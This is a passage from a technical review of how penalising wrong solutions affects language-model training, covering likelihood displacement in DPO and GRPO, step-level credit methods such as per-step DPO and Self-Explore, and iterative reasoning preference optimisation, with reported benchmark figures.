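The token-level rule above can't explain this, because it treats the logits as independent. In a real model, a logit is the inner product of the token's unembedding vector W<sub>v</sub> and the context's hidden state h. A DPO update on a single-token pair moves h in the direction W<sub>y+</sub> − W<sub>y−</sub>, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points the same way. Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate, which measures negation, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 1.5 and "Yes" at −1. If "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, the difference is −0.5. Moving h by that amount changes the logit of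 "No" by −0.5, of "Never" by −0.75 and of "Yes" by +0.5. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most.

For longer answers, the hidden states along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score for a pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

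where H<sup>+</sup> and H<sup>−</sup> are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and the rejected answer. A higher score should mean more displacement. They sorted the pairs in two chat datasets by score, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the ranking by CHES matched the ranking by displacement exactly. The preferred answers in low-scoring groups even became more likely. Counting how many edits turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, predicted nothing useful.

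Training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of their own replies, made them refuse less often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training requests before training and 33.4% afterwards. Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, so the loss often penalised one refusal for being slightly worse than another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred reply also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. The fall returned when more than 15% of the pairs were kept, so filtering meant discarding most of them.

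This experiment is about safety, not reasoning, but the same concern applies to reasoning because wrong and correct solutions can share steps. In the problem about Alice's apples, sample 5 has the same first step as sample 1, which is correct. A long solution with one late mistake can share almost all of its text with a correct one.

### The same harm in GRPO

Squeezing should be weaker in GRPO than in DPO on a fixed dataset. GRPO samples answers from the current model, so the wrong answers it penalises are usually not rare. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the squeezing analysis, points out this difference and a second one, that the effective learning rate in GRPO varies from token to token.

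However, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that fresh samples don't remove the problem. They drew eight solutions to each of a set of mathematics questions and kept the questions with both correct and wrong solutions. For each one, they applied a single GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct solutions. They reset the model before each question so no update could influence the next.

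When wrong answers were penalised, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became less likely to produce the correct solutions to many problems from the AIME competition. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, the likelihood of many correct solutions rose only slightly. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. Removing the penalties made the likelihood of correct solutions rise much more, by several times on many of the worst-affected problems. But on some problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's likelihood of producing the correct solutions rose more with penalties than without. After full training on MATH, this model also averaged higher on five mathematics tests with ordinary GRPO (41.1%) than with the penalties removed (39.8%).

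The problems with the smallest gains had wrong solutions that were nearly correct, or that had the right answer in the wrong format. One problem was to count the odd numbers that are also primes below 30. In a wrong attempt, the model listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes as much as the mistake.

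Their remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on the tokens that do most damage to the correct solutions. For each token k′ in a wrong solution it computes

$$s_{k'} = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_{k,k'}\, \langle h^{+}_{i,k},\, h^{-}_{k'} \rangle$$

The sums run over every token k of every correct solution i in the same group. Each h is a hidden state, and α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two tokens. If a token's score exceeds a threshold, NTHR multiplies that token's advantage by a factor below 1. The threshold is a multiple of the weakest average influence that any correct solution has on the group. In the problem about primes, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to sound steps. No one has to label the steps, because NTHR scores tokens by comparing them with the correct solutions.

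In the single-update test, NTHR increased the gain of the correct solutions for all three models, and by much more than sparing an equal number of random tokens did. The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. These are average scores on the five tests, in per cent:

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
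| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

NTHR scores higher every time, but only by 0.8 to 2.4 points, and small tests account for much of the difference. The 3B model's whole gain comes from one competition test, AMC, where its score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. It did very slightly worse on the other four tests together. The evidence that NTHR protects the probability of correct solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes models better at mathematics.

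### Search agents that collapse

In search agents, which are models that answer questions by repeatedly querying a search engine and reading the results, the harm seems to build up until training fails. Several groups had reported that GRPO training of these agents tends to collapse. In December 2025, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributed the collapse to the same displacement. It tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion parameters, and all four models collapsed within 300 steps.

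In the run described in most detail, the reward rises for roughly the first 60 steps, but the correct answers become no more likely. From step 60 to step 120 they become steadily less likely while the reward keeps rising, so anyone watching only the reward would miss the problem. After step 120 their probability drops sharply, the gradients explode and the reward collapses. In single-update tests at steps 120 to 140, correct answers became less likely on more than half the questions in a small sample of at most 50.

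The explanation again involves good steps inside wrong answers. A trajectory usually begins with a search query, and the model gets better at writing that query whether or not its final answer is right. By training step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct answer's search, but training still penalised those queries because the final answers were wrong. The first query had been the more likely of the two actions in a trajectory, but at around training step 110 it became less likely than the second action.

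Text from the search engine makes the problem worse. The model wouldn't have written that text itself, so it assigns lower probability to what it writes next, and the probability falls further with each round of searching. Penalties on unlikely text have more influence, as the squeezing analysis would predict. They lower these probabilities further, which strengthens the next round of penalties.

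To break this loop, Deng and colleagues added a term to the loss that acts only on answers with a zero or positive advantage. If an update makes one of the model's actions in such an answer less likely, the term penalises the drop, but only for the tokens that became less likely. Training stayed stable when the term had a weight of 0.2, while a weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse by about 20 steps. The average share of exactly correct answers on seven question sets rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7B base model and from 39.6% to 48.3% for the instruction-tuned one. The baseline figures come from the best checkpoints that earlier researchers saved before collapse, so they aren't artificially low.

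The remedy's success supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because a term that stops good answers from becoming less likely could stabilise training whatever the cause of the drop. Other researchers attribute the instability to small differences between the software that generates samples and the software that trains on them.

### What penalties do over a whole training run

Most of these explanations start from a single update. The effects of many updates are hard to add up when rewards and penalties act together, because each changes the model that the other acts on next. In a paper revised in October 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two over entire training runs, using a method they call endpoint probing.

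First they train a model to the end and collect its answers to new prompts. These answers are the endpoints, the place where training in fact arrived. Then they go back to saved checkpoints and ask whether the update at each one moves the model towards those answers. The score is an inner product of two gradients:

$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}$$

𝓛 is the training loss, and 𝓛<sub>end</sub> is the average negative log-probability of the endpoint answers. A positive δ means that a small training step makes those answers more likely. Because gradients add, this score can be computed separately for the rewards and the penalties at the same checkpoint. For both DPO and PPO, the score tracked the actual effect of one step almost perfectly.

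Training on wrong samples alone behaved as the single-step account suggests. Wang and colleagues tested negative preference optimisation, a penalty-only method for making models forget unwanted text, on Llama3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The score was positive at every checkpoint, so the penalties kept pushing the model towards the same answers even though the loss specifies no target. The task was forgetting rather than reasoning, but the result fits what Zhu and colleagues reported for mathematics.

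Wang and colleagues found that the role of penalties in DPO changed during training. They used Pythia-2.8B and chat data. On prompts like those in training, the preferred answers accounted for most of the model's movement toward its endpoint, and the penalties showed no clear direction. On prompts from a different dataset, the preferred answers at first moved the model toward the endpoint while the penalties moved it away, and later the two switched roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar switch. The updates that moved the model away from the endpoint still seemed to help, since removing the penalties early in training lowered the model's win rate, as did removing the rewards for preferred answers late in training.

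PPO and GRPO gave a different result again. For PPO, on the same two models, the rewards moved the model towards its final answers throughout, but the penalties moved it away and slightly outweighed the rewards, leaving a total just below zero. The updates were large but almost at right angles to the direction of the endpoint. GRPO showed much the same pattern with Gemma4-E4B on a tool-use task, where the total stayed close to zero.

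The single-step rule holds for each update because it is the derivative of the softmax. Wang and colleagues dispute extending it to a whole run, in which penalties would keep moving probability to the next-best answer until the model reached a good one. That extension seems to hold when penalties act alone. In PPO and GRPO, however, the rewards set the direction of training, and the penalties mainly limit the rewards' effect. The first worked example above is therefore a poor forecast of a GRPO run, although its numbers are correct.

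Wang and colleagues interpret this resistance as keeping the model exploring, but they concede that they can't tell from their scores whether it finds better answers that way. The resistance could also be displacement. The model's final answers probably share much of their text with the wrong samples it produced during training, so penalising those samples would make the final answers less likely too. Endpoint probing doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

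The researchers used the results to change the training. One version of DPO gradually shifts weight from the preferred answers to the penalties. For PPO and GRPO, they tried weakening the penalties at intervals and scaling them by a constant. For GRPO alone, they also tried strengthening the penalties as the number of problems the model solved on every attempt increased. These versions scored higher than the originals on each task tested, including the mathematics test MATH500 with Qwen3-0.6B, so the best strength for a penalty appears to depend on both the algorithm and the stage of training.

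## Finding the step where a wrong solution fails

Penalising a whole wrong solution also penalises its good steps, which can make correct solutions that share those steps less likely. A more precise method would find the step that failed and penalise only that one. But a final-answer checker doesn't mark individual steps, and human labels for them are expensive. In their 2024 paper, Setlur and colleagues get around this by cutting a wrong solution after each step, letting the model finish it several times, and checking whether it still reaches the correct answer.

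### The value of a step

The value of a step is the chance of finishing correctly from it:

$$Q_i = \mathbb{E}_{\,y_{i+1:L}\,\sim\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid x,\,y_{1:i})}\big[\, r(x, y_{1:L}) \,\big]$$

Here y<sub>1:i</sub> is the solution up to and including step i, L is the number of steps, r is the checker's mark (1 or 0), and π̃ is the policy that writes the remaining steps. The advantage of a step is the change in value that it brings:

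$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

For π̃, Setlur and colleagues chose a best-of-5 policy, which writes five completions and succeeds if at least one is correct. If a single completion succeeds with probability p, the best-of-5 value is 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

One of their illustrations is a problem about fruit. Four apples and three pears cost $25, and seven apples and six pears cost $49. What does one apple cost? The answer is $1. The table shows a wrong solution adapted from theirs, with invented success rates:

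| Step | Success in one try after this step | Best-of-5 value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49 | 0.60 | 0.990 | |
| 2. Adding them, 11x + 9y = 74 | 0.50 | 0.969 | −0.021 |
| 3. So y = 5 | 0.05 | 0.226 | −0.743 |
| 4. Then 11x = 29 | 0.05 | 0.226 | 0 |

Step 2 is true but unhelpful, because adding the equations eliminates neither unknown. Step 3 is the error. It gives the price of a pear as $5 without justification, when the correct price is $7. Step 4 follows correctly from the wrong price, so it doesn't make the solution any worse. With single completions, the advantages of steps 2 and 3 would be −0.10 and −0.45. The best-of-5 policy brings the advantage of step 2 close to zero and makes step 3 stand out as the serious error.

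Setlur and colleagues use five completions so that training can aim to improve on a policy that is already better than the model's single attempts. They also say the estimates are less noisy, because most values are then close to 1. But the noise falls only at steps from which the model usually recovers. In the example, the variance of one draw falls from 0.25 to 0.03 at step 2 but rises from 0.05 to 0.18 at step 3.

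### From values to training pairs

The method, which they call per-step DPO, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on correct solutions, then sample eight wrong solutions to each problem from it.
2. Estimate the value of every step in every wrong solution.
3. Find the first step with the lowest value and discard everything after it.
4. Pair the shortened wrong solution with a correct solution to the same problem.
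5. Train on these pairs with DPO, using the fine-tuned model as the reference.

In the example, the rejected text would end with "So y = 5", and training would leave step 4 alone.

In their experiments, Setlur and colleagues estimated each value from a single best-of-5 draw. The estimate is 1 if any of the five completions is correct and 0 otherwise, so the first step of lowest value is usually the first step after which all five fail. With the success rates above, this rule picks step 3, the real fault, about 74% of the time, step 4 about 17%, and one of the two sound steps 4%. A rule based on one completion per step would pick step 1 40% of the time and step 3 less than 30%.

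Cutting off a wrong solution after the faulty step removes the penalty on later steps but not on earlier ones. In the published pseudocode, the rejected text still contains the good steps before the fault, and the correct solution paired with it doesn't have to begin with the same steps. If the fault is in step 3 and the correct solution begins differently, DPO would lower the probability of steps 1 and 2 along with step 3.

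### The link to reinforcement learning

Theorem 6.1 in the paper covers a stricter version of the method, in which both solutions in a pair are identical up to their last step. The shared steps come from the fine-tuned model, as do the two candidates for the next step. The candidate with the higher advantage is more likely to be the preferred one, with a probability given by the logistic function σ of the difference in advantage. Under these conditions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss also maximises

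$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\text{SFT}}} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A_i}{\beta}\right) \right]$$

This is advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, in which the model imitates its own steps but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. The proof starts from a known property of DPO. If a reward r determines which answers people prefer, the best policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β). Setlur and colleagues replace the reward with the advantage and apply the result to each step.

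A smaller β makes the correction harsher. With β = 0.1, the setting used for MATH, the solution multiplies the relative probability of "So y = 5" by about 0.0006, compared with 0.81 for the unhelpful addition in step 2. With β = 0.3, the setting used for GSM8K, the factors are 0.08 and 0.93.

The theorem assumes exact advantages and a perfectly minimised loss. The practical method uses rough estimates, penalises one step per solution, and pairs it with a complete correct solution, so the equivalence holds only approximately. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement over the fine-tuned model, and the bound shrinks if training overestimates the advantages. Overestimates can also grow. If the model often reaches the right answer despite a bad step, that step gets a high value, training makes it more common, and later estimates rise further.

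### Eight times the data

Setlur and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama2-7B, using 8,000 to 128,000 synthetic problems. On both GSM8K and MATH, per-step DPO performed as well as ordinary fine-tuning with about eight times as many problems. Training on only the model's own correct solutions gave a twofold gain in data efficiency, so adding the wrong ones accounts for the remaining factor of four.

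Results depended heavily on which steps were penalized. On MATH, DPO on randomly paired correct and wrong solutions did no better than the fine-tuned model it started from, and tuning β didn't fully prevent the model from getting worse. Pairing each correct solution with the wrong one that differed most from it helped somewhat, but less than per-step DPO. All three methods used wrong solutions, so that alone doesn't explain per-step DPO's gain.

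Values measured after training fit this explanation. Per-step DPO raised the average value at each of the first eight steps, while DPO on random pairs did poorly at the early steps, where a mistake matters most. In another test, Setlur and colleagues inserted spurious steps into the data. Per-step DPO raised accuracy by more than six points over ordinary training on that data.

The eight-fold figure sounds larger than the improvement in accuracy. According to the curves Setlur and colleagues fitted, training on eight times as many problems would remove about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model still failed on more than half of the MATH problems, so removing 10% of those errors would raise accuracy by five or six percentage points. The eight-fold figure is large partly because adding correct data improves accuracy so little.

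The figure also covers only the problems saved and leaves out the computing used. For eight wrong solutions of eight steps each, five completions per step make 320 completions per problem, or more than five million for 16,000 problems. Replicating all the experiments takes about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs, or about 8,000 GPU-hours, while the OpenAI credits for the synthetic data cost about $3,000. At any price above 38 cents per GPU-hour, the computing for the whole project costs more than those credits. The method therefore makes most sense when new problems are scarce rather than merely inconvenient to generate.

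Both models date from before 2025, have 7 billion parameters and write short solutions. An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Learning to Reason by Failing*, also gives the eight-fold figure, but it is not an independent replication.

### Faults in correct solutions

The same search can find spurious steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In the solution about Betty's wallet, the irrelevant claim that she needs 100 × 2 = $200 gets a low advantage because the model often goes wrong after writing it. The full version of per-step DPO also cuts correct solutions at the first step whose value is low relative to the others, and uses the shortened text as a rejected answer. At every data size tested on MATH, this gave a lower test error than using wrong solutions alone.

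Setlur and colleagues also tried using the advantages without any penalties. They collected correct and wrong solutions, removed those whose worst step was in the bottom half by advantage, and fine-tuned on the rest. This did better than fine-tuning on unfiltered correct solutions and avoided the plateau which that method had reached as its data grew, but it still did worse than per-step DPO. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing which steps are good, though penalising the bad ones seems to help further.

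### When the starting model has memorised too much

The method can only find faults that show up as failed completions. To study this limit, Setlur and colleagues used a puzzle in which two chains of numbers start from the same number, such as 8–17–14–13 and 8–3–10–1. The model receives a shuffled list of the links and must write the path from 8 to 13.

Only the second number is hard to predict, because after writing 17 the model can copy the rest from the links. To choose between 17 and 3 on a new puzzle, it has to trace the path backwards from 13. But it can memorise the choice on the training puzzles, and then it will be right only half the time on new ones.

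They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on 30,000 of these puzzles and started per-step DPO from three different checkpoints. Test error fell sharply when per-step DPO started from iteration 60 or from iteration 200, where the loss on held-out puzzles was lowest, while further fine-tuning on correct paths barely changed it. From iteration 580, per-step DPO gained nothing over ordinary fine-tuning. The model had memorised the training puzzles by then, so its completions succeeded and the value of the second number was already high.

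This experiment comes closer to the conditions of Theorem 6.1 than the mathematics experiments do, because the two answers in each pair share their earlier steps and the model supplies new pairs after every update. It is a toy task, so it is weak evidence of how much memorisation would be too much in mathematics. But it suggests looking for faults before the model overfits its training data. In the RFT experiments, the team sampled the model's own solutions after training it for two epochs instead of five.

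### The earlier version, Self-Explore

Setlur and colleagues took their practical method from *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), published two months earlier. Hwang's team sampled four completions after each step of a wrong solution to find the "first pit", the first step from which all four failed. They discarded wrong solutions that had no such step.

Their pairs differ from those in Setlur's pseudocode. The problem and all the steps before the pit become the prompt, so DPO neither rewards nor penalises them. The rejected text is the pit alone, and the preferred text is a complete correct ending that the model wrote by continuing from the step before the pit. They leave out the steps after the pit because those steps may be sound in themselves, like step 4 in the fruit problem, and penalising them could make the model less coherent.

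They tested these choices on DeepSeek-Math-7B. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Preferred text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| Correct ending | Pit only | 78.47 | 37.68 |
| Correct ending | Pit and everything after it | 75.89 | 36.82 |
| Next correct step only | Pit only | 75.74 | 35.76 |

Training on whole-solution pairs raised the starting model's MATH score of 34.82% by only 0.1 points. All the step-level versions did better, and the best one penalised as little as possible while rewarding a complete correct ending. Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B also did better with step-level pairs than with whole-solution pairs.

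Sampling more completions per step didn't help. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number from 4 to 32 for Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 70.96% to 70.05% on GSM8K and from 17.48% to 17.10% on MATH. With more attempts, some completion succeeds even after a poor step, so the rule places the pit later. On MATH, it moved from step 1.86 to step 3.13 on average. Hwang and colleagues argue that a step is worth avoiding if the model rarely recovers from it.

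Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the completions. In a smaller test with 5,800 pairs, Mistral reached 68.46% on GSM8K with its own completions but 66.79% with those of DeepSeek-Math, although DeepSeek-Math solves more problems. Mistral did best, at 69.14%, when GPT-4 identified the wrong step directly and wrote a new ending. A stronger model's completions show which errors that model can recover from, which may differ from the errors Mistral can recover from, and their style is also less like Mistral's own.

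### The lowest value is not always the mistake

On hard problems, a low value may have little to do with the step itself. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty. If a correct first step leaves this chance unchanged, four completions from that step would all fail 81% of the time, and Self-Explore would mark the step as the pit. This may partly explain why the pits on MATH came so early.

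*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) divides wrong solutions into capability gaps, near misses and solutions with a pit that can be located. The pit is the first step where the best reachable value falls to a fixed threshold or below, with value measured from step 0, before any reasoning. A sign error after a valid start is a clear example, because the value is high before the error and near zero after it. Pits in this study tended to come late in the solution.

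A reader who checks each step in isolation may pick a different one. In the fruit problem, this reader would find nothing wrong with step 2, although it lowers the chance of success. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) also points out that the first visible inconsistency can result from an earlier mistake. *HPFA* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step whose replacement can lead to the right answer. It tests a step by keeping the steps before it and resampling that step and the rest.

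The first mistake is still worth looking for. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined 601 wrong solutions from a GRPO run and found that early errors typically carried through to the end. In such cases, correcting a later step would leave the original error in place.

### Asking the model where it went wrong

Sampling completions becomes impractical when solutions are long. In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), solutions averaged nearly 7,000 tokens, and more than 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step. Sampling five completions from each of the first 50 steps would require 250 long continuations for a single wrong solution, and in most cases would still not reach the first error.

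Yang and colleagues' method, intervention training, uses a written reference solution. The model compares its own wrong solution with the reference, finds the first incorrect step and writes a replacement for that step alone. The researchers discard replacements that contain the final answer, fine-tune the model on the correct steps followed by the replacement, and then continue with ordinary GRPO. This makes the correct part of a wrong solution more likely, whereas GRPO alone would penalise it.

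They tested the replacements on 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, sampling 32 continuations for each:

| Starting point | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Good steps before the error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Good steps and the error | 0.071% | 29 |
| Good steps and a replacement | 1.56% | 80 |
| Good steps and a replacement written without the reference | 0.171% | 47 |

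The second and third rows show a limit of value-based methods. Removing the error barely changed the success rate, because the model usually failed when continuing from the good steps too. The advantage of the wrong step was therefore close to zero, and per-step DPO would have had almost nothing to detect. A better next step helped, but the model needed the reference solution to write one, and more than 98% of continuations still failed.

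The results also depended on which text the model learned to imitate. After fine-tuning on the good steps and the replacement, the model solved 202 of 235 other problems at least once. Leaving out the good steps reduced this to 162, and adding the successful ending reduced it to 111. Yang and colleagues suggest that a fixed ending leaves the model less room to explore. Self-Explore did best with complete correct endings, but it used them in DPO pairs on easier problems, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

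After intervention training and reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 25.62% on IMO-AnswerBench, a selection of olympiad problems. The abstract emphasises the gain of nearly 14 points over the untrained model, but reinforcement learning alone reached 23.46%, and the remaining difference of about two points was measured on only 40 problems. Across all four test sets, the average was 34.9% with intervention training and 32.0% without it. The paper's larger gap, 33.7% to 28.3%, comes from an average that includes scores on the training problems. Fine-tuning on the reference solutions before reinforcement learning gave only 21.2%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from seeing correct solutions.

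Yang and colleagues didn't compare their method with step-level value estimates, partly because good estimates would have required a lot of computation. Their results show that a model can use a reference solution to correct itself, but not that this works better than per-step DPO on problems where both are practical.

### Step-level credit during reinforcement learning

Per-step DPO collects its pairs before training, so they become outdated as the model changes. *VinePPO* (2024) applied the same kind of value estimate to reinforcement learning. It replaces PPO's second network, which predicts values, with the average result of several completions from each intermediate point. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), VinePPO beat the PPO baselines in the same study on GSM8K and MATH. It still requires a lot of computation, since sampling K completions at each of L points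 adds K × L continuations to every solution.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, avoid most of that computation by sampling from only one point. The model reads one of its failed solutions and identifies the first wrong step, this time without a reference solution. Training then returns to the point just before that step and samples a group of new continuations. GRPO compares these continuations and trains the model only on their tokens, not on the shared beginning. The method, SRPO, adds this group to the usual group of complete solutions.

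Their theory shows why the location matters. Let p be the share of points in the model's solutions where a different next step would be clearly better. A method that always knew these points would need only p² times as many samples as one that chose points at random. If p were 0.1, it would need a hundredth as many, and the guaranteed improvement per update would be about five times as large. This assumes that the model never misidentifies a point and that other points offer almost no room for improvement.

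The model sometimes chooses a point that comes after an error. New continuations fixed the solution nearly twice as often when all the steps before the chosen point were correct. On a set of ten mathematics, science, strategy and common-sense benchmarks, SRPO still outperformed both GRPO and a version that returned to random steps. The comparison with random steps isolates the effect of choosing the step, because the two versions differ only in where their extra continuations start. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, SRPO learned two to three times faster than either. This is the closest later counterpart to the eight-fold result, but it measures training speed, not the number of problems saved.

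Other methods use an outside model to find the mistake. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) penalises the error but not the correct steps before it. It also describes an earlier method in which a large model finds the first wrong step, and the reward for a wrong solution depends on the share of its steps before that error. A solution with one late mistake and one that was wrong from the start therefore get different rewards, but each solution still gets a single reward for all its steps.

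*My FAULT* (2026) tests whether step-level penalties fall on the right steps in agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions. A separate language model reviewed 300 failed attempts and marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. GRPO gives every step the same credit, so its placement was close to random. GiGPO, which assigns credit according to the state the agent is in, concentrated its penalties on fewer steps but rarely on the marked one. FAULT, in which the model diagnoses its own failures, placed penalties most accurately. Some of the agreement between the judge and the model being trained may reflect similar tendencies in how they interpret failed attempts, since both are language models.

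*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), another survey, found that most training methods for language models still calculate the advantage from the complete solution and give every token the same signal.

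## Repeated rounds of training on pairs of right and wrong solutions

Training on pairs of whole solutions brought little or no gain in the step-level studies by Setlur's and Hwang's teams. Pang, Yuan and colleagues got much larger gains from the same kind of pair in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). They added one term to the DPO loss and repeated the training with fresh samples from the improved model.

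### How a round works

They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a model from 2023. On GSM8K, which has about 7,500 training problems, a round goes like this:

1. Sample 30 solutions to each problem from the current model.
2. Sort them into correct and wrong by their final answers, and add the human-written solution to the correct ones so that there is always at least one.
3. Drop the problem if there are no wrong solutions.
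4. Go down both lists together, restarting each list when it runs out, until there are ten pairs.
5. Train the current model on the pairs, with a frozen copy of itself as the reference model.
6. Return to step 1 with the new model.

STaR, RFT and ReST-EM restart from the original model before each fine-tuning, but here each round continues training the model from the previous round. For Alice's apples, the pairing rule would match samples 1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6, 1 and 7, and so on. Sample 3, which reaches the right answer through a spurious step, would be the preferred solution in three of the ten pairs.

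The loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x, y^+, y^-) \;-\; \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

where |y<sup>+</sup>| is the length of the correct solution in tokens. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solution. DPO alone can make correct solutions less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two. The added term rises whenever the correct solution loses probability.

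The added term has much less weight than DPO at the start of training. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the values used on GSM8K, DPO initially pushes up the log-probability of the correct solution with a weight of 0.05, while the added term has a weight of 0.005 for a solution of 200 tokens. DPO's weight shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair, but the added term's weight stays constant. The weights are about equal when the log-ratios of the correct and wrong solutions differ by 30, and the added term is stronger after that.

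Pang and colleagues also tested the method on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The figures are accuracy in per cent with one answer per problem:

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions, one round | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO, one round | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
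| DPO with the added term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

The added term made a large difference on GSM8K and MATH. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions before DPO did not have the same effect, even though both use the same text. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the correct solutions, and lowered it by more if the model had been fine-tuned first. With the added term, their log-probability rose.

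Changes in the log-probability of correct solutions can't fully explain the changes in accuracy. Plain DPO barely changed that log-probability on either ARC or MATH, yet it raised accuracy by five points on ARC and not at all on MATH.

### Against training on correct solutions only

Pang and colleagues trained the correct-only control for one round, so it is comparable only to the first round of training on pairs. After that round, the model trained on pairs scored higher than the control by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC and 0.9 on MATH. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so a difference of 0.9 could be chance. The final GSM8K score of 81.6% came after three more rounds, so its lead over the control's 65.2% may partly reflect the additional training rather than the use of wrong solutions.

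On GSM8K, the paired method still beat the control by 7.9 points when both had twice as much data (74.8% to 66.9%), so more data doesn't account for the difference. Two rounds of the paired method reached 78.0%, so new pairs from the improved model helped more than additional pairs from the old one.

The log-probabilities suggest why fine-tuning on correct solutions alone worked less well than training on pairs. Fine-tuning also made wrong solutions to the same problems more likely, almost as likely as the correct ones. Correct and wrong solutions share a style and many of their steps, and the fine-tuning loss does not distinguish between them. Training on pairs made the correct solutions more likely while making the wrong ones less likely.

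### Where the rounds stop paying

On GSM8K, the four rounds raised accuracy by 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 percentage points. The last gain amounts to about seven problems in a test of 1,319, which is small enough to be due to chance. Pang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the fixed set of training problems.

The method also yields fewer pairs each round, because the model makes fewer mistakes on the training problems as it improves, and a problem without a wrong solution yields no pairs. On ARC the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. In the later rounds the team sampled at a higher temperature, hoping to get enough wrong solutions. Penalising mistakes that appear only at a high temperature is less useful, because the model would rarely make them otherwise, and riskier, because of the squeezing effect.

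Over the rounds of training, the accuracy of a majority vote over 32 samples rose from 70.7% to 88.7% on GSM8K and from 18.8% to 29.1% on MATH. The training therefore did more than make the model give its usual answer more consistently, which would have left the vote's accuracy about the same.

Other work from the same year found a similar pattern, with some setbacks. In *Mars-PO* (2024), which applies preference training to systems of several models, accuracy generally rose over three rounds but dipped slightly between some of them. *AIPO* (2024) divided a fixed amount of data among different numbers of rounds. More rounds improved the results but also made the models' replies much longer, and the paper warns that excessive length can eventually reduce performance. The added likelihood term does nothing specific to limit length.

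### Wrong solutions from a stronger model

A small model can also learn from a stronger model's solutions, which developers call distillation. The usual practice is again to keep the correct ones. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, propose a method for using both, reinforcement distillation, or REDI. It has two stages. The first fine-tunes the small model, the student, on the stronger model's correct solutions. The second trains it on correct and wrong solutions together with the loss

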